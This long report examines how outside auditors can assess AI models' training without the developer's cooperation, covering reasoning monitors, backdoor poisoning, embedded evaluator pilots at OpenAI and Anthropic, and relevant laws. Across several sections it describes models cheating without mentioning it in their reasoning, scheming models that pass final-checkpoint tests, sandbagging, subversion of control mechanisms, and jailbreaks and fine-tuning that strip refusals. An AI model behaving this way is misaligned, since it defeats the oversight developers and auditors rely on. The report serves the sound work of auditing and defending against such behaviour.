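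A more direct test is to give the model tasks where cheating leaves evidence in the answer, then count how often its reasoning fails to mention the cheating. This would have exposed the change in Google's run. The test works best on problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. METR found in 2025 that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. But OpenAI's later study found that better base models and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning, so the auditor has to keep finding harder problems. The test also requires the raw chain of thought, which many commercial services hide or summarise.

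An auditor with the weights could use Højmark and colleagues' method, because it needs only two copies of the finished model and the means to fine-tune them. But the method may miss some related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model that simply wants reward would probably be noticeable at first through "honest tests", in which the model correctly understands its situation. Other models might want to be deployed regardless of reward, and Redwood expects such motives to pose different risks. A model like this could care little about a grader's preferences about Python code and still behave well in any test that affects its release.

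These tests can't identify the cause of what they find. Cheating that the model doesn't mention looks the same whether it came from a deliberate penalty, an accidental one, a long series of fixes or the ordinary penalty for drifting from the reference model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, but it requires access to the training run, which an outsider doesn't have. An auditor who catches a model cheating without saying so can stop relying on its reasoning, whatever the cause. It is harder to interpret a test that finds nothing, because the developer may also have trained the model on the published versions of these tests.

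## How should an audit be run without the developer's help?

When a developer won't answer questions about training, the auditor has to guess, and it is risky to rely on one guess. A safer audit works with several possible training recipes, measures how well each tool performs under each of them, and reports which findings hold whichever recipe is true. It has six steps:

1. List the recipes that fit the public facts.
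2. Test which earlier models the target descends from or learned from.
3. Choose reference models.
4. Calibrate each tool on fully open models, trained in ways that resemble each candidate recipe.
5. Run the audit under each recipe.
6. Report which findings hold under all of them.

Suppose the weights auditor and the API auditor both want to know whether a model writes less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found such mentions made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe vulnerabilities.

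### Recipes and ancestors

The developer's own documents may offer little to start from. For example, the model card for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, at NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists both the collection and the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". An auditor can also draw candidate training recipes from other parties' claims, even disputed ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese developers of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). An auditor of one of these companies' models can leave the dispute unsettled and keep one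 recipe with distillation and one without.

For the coding question, the list might contain three explanations:

- The developer trained the model to avoid sensitive subjects, and the worse code is a side effect.
- The model picked up the association from its pretraining text.
- Someone trained the behaviour in deliberately, and also trained the model not to reveal it.

The auditor should include the deliberate explanation even if it seems unlikely, because the tools are most likely to fail if that explanation is true.

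Provenance tests can then shorten the list or add to it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, sold a model called Composer 2 under its own name. It had built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, which became public knowledge only after an independent developer identified the base, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). An auditor who considered only Anysphere's training would have left out the training Moonshot had already done.

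The weights auditor can look for the target's ancestor by comparing the target's weights with those of public models. The API auditor should first check that the service appears to run a single model, and then has to rely on token counts, agreement with public models on short prompts, and writing style. If several ancestors remain possible, both auditors consider all of them in later steps.

### References and calibration

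A weights auditor who finds a pretrained ancestor of the model can use it and any later checkpoints as reference models, and should note which part of training each comparison covers. The API auditor may have no reference model, but the coding question doesn't need one. Both auditors can write each programming task twice, once with a sensitive subject in the background and once with a neutral one, and compare the model's responses to the two versions.

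When auditors search for hidden behaviours that nobody has thought of yet, they need to know how often the search succeeds. Olmo 3 is suitable for measuring this because its training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. To imitate the three explanations, the auditor could train some copies to avoid sensitive subjects, continue pretraining others on documents that link those subjects with bad code, and train a third group on insecure code and then train it not to confess. Only copies that show the behaviour are useful for measuring the success rate. The auditor also needs harmless copies to measure false alarms, and whoever runs the search shouldn't know which copies are which.

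Small samples give rough estimates. If the search finds the behaviour in 16 of 20 copies, the estimated power is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

The cost depends mainly on which stage the auditor wants to imitate. Training a model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens, that is

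6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about three hours on a GPU that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Eighty copies, 20 for each explanation and 20 harmless ones, would take about 230 GPU-hours, or $700 at an assumed $3 an hour. Pretraining a single copy from scratch on 5 trillion tokens would take 50,000 times as long as one of these short runs and cost about $440,000. Most auditors can therefore vary the post-training but have to accept the pretraining that an open developer has already done.

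Running the tools costs extra. AuditBench, for example, required 896 runs for each tool it tested. The largest remaining uncertainty is whether a search that works on a model with 7 billion parameters will work as well on a commercial model many times larger.

### Wording the results

Say that each auditor writes 1,000 tasks in both versions, and that the model produces severe flaws in 30% of the sensitive versions and 20% of the neutral ones. These figures are invented. The standard error of the difference is about

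√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1000 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 1000) ≈ 0.019,

so a gap of 10 percentage points is more than five standard errors from zero. It would be just as real under any of the three explanations. The weights auditor then gives the same tasks to the pretrained ancestor, adapted so that it can continue them as plain text, and finds no gap. Both auditors also search for other hidden triggers and find none.

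For each result, a useful report states the finding, the training recipe it assumes, the power of the test under that recipe, and what would overturn the finding.

| Finding | Assumed recipe | Power | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights auditor: the model writes severe flaws more often when a task mentions a sensitive subject | None | Over 99% for a gap of 10 points, about 76% for 5 points | Errors in how the auditor identified flaws, or no gap on a fresh set of tasks |
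| Weights auditor: the gap arose after pretraining | The public pretrained model is the true starting point | Over 99% for a gap of 10 points in the ancestor, if the plain-text prompts work as well | A different ancestor, or a gap in this one with better prompts |
| API auditor: the service writes severe flaws more often when a task mentions a sensitive subject | None for the training, but the service stayed the same during the test | Over 99% for a gap of 10 points, about 76% for 5 points | A change of model or settings that affected one version of the tasks more than the other |
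| Both auditors: the search found no other trigger | Side effect, pretraining or deliberate training | 80%, 60% and 20% respectively (invented) | One working trigger, or a plausible recipe under which the search has less power |

The auditors shouldn't average the three powers in the last row unless they have good reason to think the recipes are equally likely. The summary should give the lowest figure, 20%. At that power, a search that finds nothing hardly changes the estimated risk, as the AuditBench figures showed.

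The second row's finding, that post-training caused the behavior, is much more fragile than the first row's finding that the model shows the behavior, because it depends on the family tree as well as the tests. Neither auditor can conclude that the developer intended the behavior. The API auditor can't even attribute the gap to the model's weights, because an instruction from the provider could have caused it.

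### Why absence is harder to establish

One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can do something. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a simulated corporate network to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. Whatever training Moonshot used, the model can attack a small, weakly defended network when someone gives it initial access.

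In the same assessment, Kimi K3 attempted 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and never built an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. The best models did so on 20 tasks on average. When something happens in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/41, or about 7%. That limit applies only to similar tasks, prompts and software. Better prompts or extra training might bring out the ability, and an outside auditor knows less than the developer about which ones to try.

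Rare triggers are harder still to rule out. If a trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary prompts, a test of 100,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker can choose a much rarer phrase, and may not need much data to plant it. Commentary in War on the Rocks cites research by Anthropic and the UK institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) in a 13-billion-parameter model. That backdoor only made the model write gibberish, so covert sabotage might need more documents. But an auditor who doesn't have the training data can't search for the documents, however many there are.

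### What government testers have found

CAISI's audits of Chinese models show how much testers can learn from published weights. The most thorough is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and ran them on its own servers. It used weights rounded to eight bits because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check for setup errors, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

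Details of the prompt still affected the scores. CAISI used an answer format that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An auditor who hadn't found that recommendation would have underestimated the model.

CAISI lists the developer's claims separately from its own results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 60.7. The larger gap on the private test would be expected if Z.ai had trained on the public problems or similar ones, but also if GLM-5.2 were simply worse at PortBench's task, translating whole programs into another language, so these scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

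The same difficulty affects CAISI's findings on other models. CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models in September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and on Kimi K2 Thinking that December.

| Model | What the testers found | Training explanations that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | With a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass safeguards), it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Little safety training, or safety training that later stages weakened |
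| Kimi K2 Thinking | It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | Chinese pretraining text, or answers that Moonshot chose for post-training |
| GLM-5.2 | It refused most overtly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks | Safety training that covered only chat, or a decision to allow such work |
| Kimi K3 | It reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models | Less training on hacking, or distillation that copied some skills better than others |

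An auditor with Kimi K2 Thinking's pretrained checkpoint could begin to separate the two explanations by testing that checkpoint in both languages. The result also shows the risk of testing in only one language, since a tester who used only English would have called the model relatively uncensored.

Commentators have been more willing than the testers to explain the results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Just Security reports that a White House official has also said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Distillation is a reasonable addition to the list of possible training methods, but a low score on hacking tasks is poor evidence for it, because models can be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

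CAISI words its conclusions cautiously. It calls GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only with prompts. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted before its weights came out. They called the results preliminary and gave the overall estimate a wider confidence interval. These statements include the findings and much of what would overturn them, but not how likely the tests were to find hidden behaviour, which the evaluations weren't designed to measure.

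### Practical limits

CAISI avoided the Chinese developers' own APIs and warned that tests through them might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. An auditor with only API access has to use the provider's API, and the provider can replace the model or change its settings at any time. The auditor can mix the sensitive and neutral tasks in random order so that a change affects both equally. The auditor can also repeat a fixed set of prompts throughout the audit, recording the date, the stated model version and the complete reply each time. If the repeated answers shift suddenly, the auditor can't pool results from before and after the shift.

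Hidden system prompts are harder to deal with. If a provider instructs its model to be careful with political subjects, an auditor using the API will measure the combined effect of the instruction and the training. Testing the same model through another company's service may help. If a gap appears on only one service, it probably comes from how that service runs the model. The weights are the more likely source of a gap that appears on both, although both companies could be using the developer's recommended prompt.

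Terms of service can stop an audit. Many providers forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and many forbid customers from training competing models on the replies, which could rule out some ways of calibrating a tool. Providers also watch for distillation. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies they accuse of it extracted written reasoning in bulk and spread their requests over many routes. An auditor who collects tens of thousands of reasoning traces could easily be mistaken for a distiller and lose the account. Asking for permission first avoids this, but it also identifies the auditor's account, so the provider could treat it differently from other accounts.

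Auditors working without the developer's help have only partial legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing over a breach of its terms, and a test for flattery or political bias may not count as security research. An auditor who has downloaded the model's weights is safer, because testing them doesn't involve anyone else's computers, but the model's licence still applies.

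Money and timing limit even government audits. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models.

An outside auditor also can't make a developer fix anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response that it linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, but an outsider would have to repeat the test to find out.

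### Buyers of open-weight models

Businesses that use open-weight models now face the same questions as the weights auditor. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

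In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. They add that others can download, adapt and rename a model and build it into products without disclosing its origin. A buyer of such a product may not know which developer's training to ask about.

The China technology expert Samm Sacks had already argued in July that the safety question is who owns and operates the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*. This is a good answer to the worry that customer data will reach China, and IANS reports that the committees themselves accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces that risk. But moving a model to another server doesn't change what it has learned, so if training has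 made it write worse code on sensitive subjects, it will still do so in the United States.

Another reply is that closed models are no easier to trust. In KrASIA's *Why open weight AI is the new frontier*, the engineer Eugene Lee points out that outsiders can't see a closed model's training data or alignment methods, or whether it has a backdoor. Lee is right, and a buyer of open weights can at least run provenance tests and keep a fixed copy. The chairmen's concern about undisclosed training therefore also applies to American closed models. The difference is how far a buyer trusts the developer, which no test of the weights can settle.

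Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a standard for tracing where models come from, an "AI bill of materials", and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Until measures like these exist, buyers have to do much of the work themselves. Microsoft, for instance, now leaves safety evaluation to the customer for models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones.

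An auditor can rely only partly on a published evaluation of the original model. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* advises companies to test the exact model and configuration they use, and to keep an inventory of base models and fine-tuned versions. According to the House report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), further work on Zhipu's newest model cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. A buyer who relies on tests of the original could therefore receive a modified copy that answers almost all the requests the original refused.

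## What could developers disclose, and what do auditors get now?

Developers could answer many of these questions from their own records, which show where each training stage started and what it rewarded. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for sharing such records in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that prompting a model can show that it fails on particular inputs, but reveals little about why it fails or how it behaves on untested inputs. White-box access lets auditors search for failures with gradients, study activations and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. They say auditors also need "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results to trace a problem to its source. In their view, developers can provide all this safely through restricted interfaces, supervised on-site work and legal agreements.

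Later evidence only partly supports their case for white-box access. White-box tools barely helped AuditBench's agent on most models, although fine-tuning did restore hidden abilities in the UK institute's sandbagging game. Their case for information about training has held up better, because an auditor with all the weights but the wrong reference model can still misidentify the reward or the teacher.

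Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test of the final checkpoint comes too late to catch harm a model does inside the company long before its release. How much harm the model can do there depends partly on the company's monitoring. Apollo Research's example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems much earlier in development.

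### Apollo Research's proposal for reviewing training

In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that third parties carry out "training-run assessments", which examine a model's post-training as well as the finished model. Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, though it is very uncertain about this. It argues that a scheming model can pass a test of its final checkpoint only if it judges well when to scheme and nobody can follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might have worse judgment or reason more openly.

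The risk of sharing a record depends on the kind of secret it contains. Diffuse secrets, such as training data, are valuable to a competitor only in bulk, so a developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much data leaves. Concentrated secrets, such as an architecture or a detail of the RL algorithm, fit in a few sentences. An evaluator who has learned one can't unlearn it, so the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

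The first step would be to test intermediate checkpoints, which would show whether a behaviour appeared during training and later stopped being visible. The developer could run the evaluator's tests itself and return the transcripts, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints through an API, which allows follow-up questions. If the evaluator could also measure token probabilities or activations, it could use the same checkpoints as the reference models it lacks. The main secret at risk is the raw chain of thought, which competitors could use for distillation. Apollo Research treats this risk as diffuse, but the limits on outgoing data may have to be tight, because Rawat and colleagues' small student models improved at mathematics after about 1,000 answers from a teacher model. Copying a leading model's general abilities would take far more.

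Inspecting the SFT datasets, RL environments, reward models and RL transcripts would show an evaluator what training rewarded. Only the transcripts can show whether a model schemed on real training tasks and earned reward for it, because a checkpoint test covers only the evaluator's own scenarios. The transcripts can also help to distinguish one faulty dataset from a weak pressure spread over hundreds of environments, which is harder to fix. The training data are a diffuse secret, but to interpret the transcripts an evaluator also needs concentrated secrets, such as the RL objective, the batch size and how the developer filters out bad answers. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

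A review of the developer's decisions would cover what the data can't show. The developer would log each warning sign it noticed and how it responded, such as by repairing a grader or adding examples of better behaviour. An auditor could then judge how much indirect pressure those responses had put on the signs that auditors read. Apollo Research expects developers to find this log easier to share than data, because they can redact it. A redacted log may still reveal important secrets, since one line can show which fix worked. The log would also miss anything the developer did by accident. Google penalised written reasoning by mistake, so nobody would have logged the penalty as a decision, but an inspection of the reward code might have found it.

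Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how much of this indirect pressure is acceptable. It also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. But it makes a good point that testing the final model can delay a release, while auditors can review training as it happens.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

Outside testers previously worked under tighter rules. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before publication. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

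On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the company said outsiders would be able to assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. OpenAI named four partners on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

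| Organisation | What it examines | What OpenAI said it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people for four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, and researchers to explain them |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
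| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training runs | A place inside OpenAI for its interpretability researchers |

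Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Apollo Research's terms are the most relevant to training. As written, they cover checkpoints, data and the developer's decisions, which Apollo had asked for in its July proposal.

Apollo Research set out to assess four claims, the first of which is "Training did not incentivize subversion". Subversion here means attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. The claim is hard to establish because it covers the whole of training. Suppose that one RL environment in 1,000 rewards subversion, and that an evaluator inspects 500 at random and always recognises a bad one. The chance of missing them all is

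0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

With 3,000 environments, it falls to about 5%. Even inspecting every grader might not settle the matter, because models can generalise from what training rewarded, as in Anthropic's credential-guessing case.

The publication rules give Apollo Research some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo Research's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

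Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its public report can't include results on models that OpenAI hasn't released, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces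 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while discussions continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements and a memo in which Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims.

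Chen disputes Meinke's account of what OpenAI intended, but the quoted reply doesn't specify what access OpenAI did intend to give. The November announcement doesn't settle this either, because it promised "selected" checkpoints and "relevant" data without specifying who would choose them. Apollo Research had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The talks were still going on when Faisal wrote on 5 December.

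If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo Research could at most conclude that one part of one model's training didn't reward subversion. It wouldn't see whether an earlier stage had produced a tendency like the political lean in Liu and colleagues' models, which mostly survived DPO on balanced data.

### Anthropic's pledge and METR's first reports

Anthropic made its promise first, in an essay that September by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

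In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this access. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

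METR published its first results on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work had begun on 12 August, a month before the pledge. It took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, although METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

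METR was able to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic's programme has therefore produced published findings sooner than OpenAI's. But both documents are about how far AI is speeding up AI research. They don't assess what Anthropic's training rewarded, the part of the pledge that matters most for auditing the training objective.

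Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the strongest and also applies to OpenAI's pilot. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors' authority comes from law.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons for some of this caution. Anthropic argues that information about its safety work, such as details about compute and training, can help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's report were meant to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a commercial interest, but it is also a safety argument if the competitors who would benefit are less careful.

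Outside evaluators increase this risk because they work for several companies. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who learns a useful RL method at one will still know it when working with the other. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but researchers will still remember what they learned. Each new account and laptop also gives attackers another way in. Early publication can also do harm by revealing a weakness before the developer has fixed it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks assessors for time to make such fixes.

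These arguments don't justify withholding everything. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no points on disclosing how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. The company had said only that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers. A developer could disclose far more without helping competitors much. It could state the order of its training stages, which about half the companies in the 2025 index already do, and whether any reward depended on the chain of thought. Each disclosure would take one sentence and would help an auditor avoid some of the worst guesses.

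### Ways to reveal less

One compromise lets the developer keep the data. In Apollo Research's version, the evaluator writes instructions for a grading model, and the developer runs it over the training transcripts and returns only the scores. Scores alone are of limited use, because someone has to read the flagged transcripts to tell real cases from false ones. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts show subversion, and the grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Apollo Research therefore suggests also returning the highest-scoring examples, or those on which different graders disagree most. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer ran the grader on all the data. This is a proposal, and Apollo Research reports no trial of it on a commercial model's training.

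OpenAI has tried something similar with its safety tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, it estimated how dangerous they could become if someone fine-tuned them for harm. Repeating those experiments would have been expensive, so outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results instead, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. This shows that reviewers can improve a procedure without running it, though in this case they didn't review the original training.

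Some evaluators already work in secure rooms, on the developer's premises and equipment. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this for months. Lawyers have inspected training data under similar rules. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let authors who were suing it over copyright examine data at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. Secure rooms protect bulk data well, but visitors can still remember short passages.

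Evaluators also need to keep their tests private. If a developer runs an evaluator's tests on its own machines, the developer sees them and could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both sides' privacy.

Cryptography can also support claims about training data. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. A developer that publishes the hash of its dataset before training can't later swap in a cleaner dataset without detection. But the hash doesn't prove that the developer trained on that dataset, or that it used no other data.

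Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to close this gap in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer hands over a record of the training, including the data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can rerun a few short segments and check that they lead from one checkpoint to nearly the next. A cheaper check uses the fact that models briefly overfit to what they have just seen. In simplified form, the verifier computes for each text x

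m(x) = [ ℓ_before(x) − ℓ_after(x) ] − average of [ ℓ_before(u) − ℓ_after(u) ],

where ℓ_before and ℓ_after are the losses at the two checkpoints and the average runs over texts u that the model never saw. If the loss on x falls from 3.00 to 2.90 while the loss on unseen text falls from 3.00 to 2.98, m(x) is 0.08, which suggests that the model did train on x in that segment. A text that the developer falsely listed would score about zero.

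The method caught a wide range of attempts to cheat in experiments on small language models such as GPT-2. However, to prove a claim, the developer has to show the verifier the data and the checkpoints. Spot checks could also miss a few hundred undeclared documents, which may be enough to plant a backdoor.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that a particular dataset and training procedure produced a model, without revealing the data or the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) demonstrates this for an image network with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took roughly 15 minutes for each training step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and commercial language models are many thousands of times larger. The proof would confirm only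 that the developer followed the stated procedure. Someone would still have to examine the data and the reward to find out whether they encouraged bad behaviour.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws gives an independent auditor a right to the full training recipe. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of the training objective. Besides the public summary of training content, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation covering the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Regulators can request this documentation, but the public and outside auditors have no right to it. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

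The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. It provides a standard documentation form and calls for developers of models with systemic risk to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

American state laws concentrate on safety plans and incidents:

| Law | What it requires | What an auditor learns about training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public summary of training content, and technical documentation for regulators | Broad sources of data, with methods and objectives going only to regulators |
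| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days | Little, unless the company volunteers it or a whistleblower reports it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Little, unless the company volunteers it |
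| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Depends on which records the auditors can see |

SB 53 also requires large developers to state how much outside evaluators contributed to their risk assessments, and lets them redact trade secrets. New York's rules apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

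Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal requirement would remove one weakness of the current pilots, which is that developers can narrow or end them. But an audit that only checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework will cover the rewards and data used in training only where that framework does.
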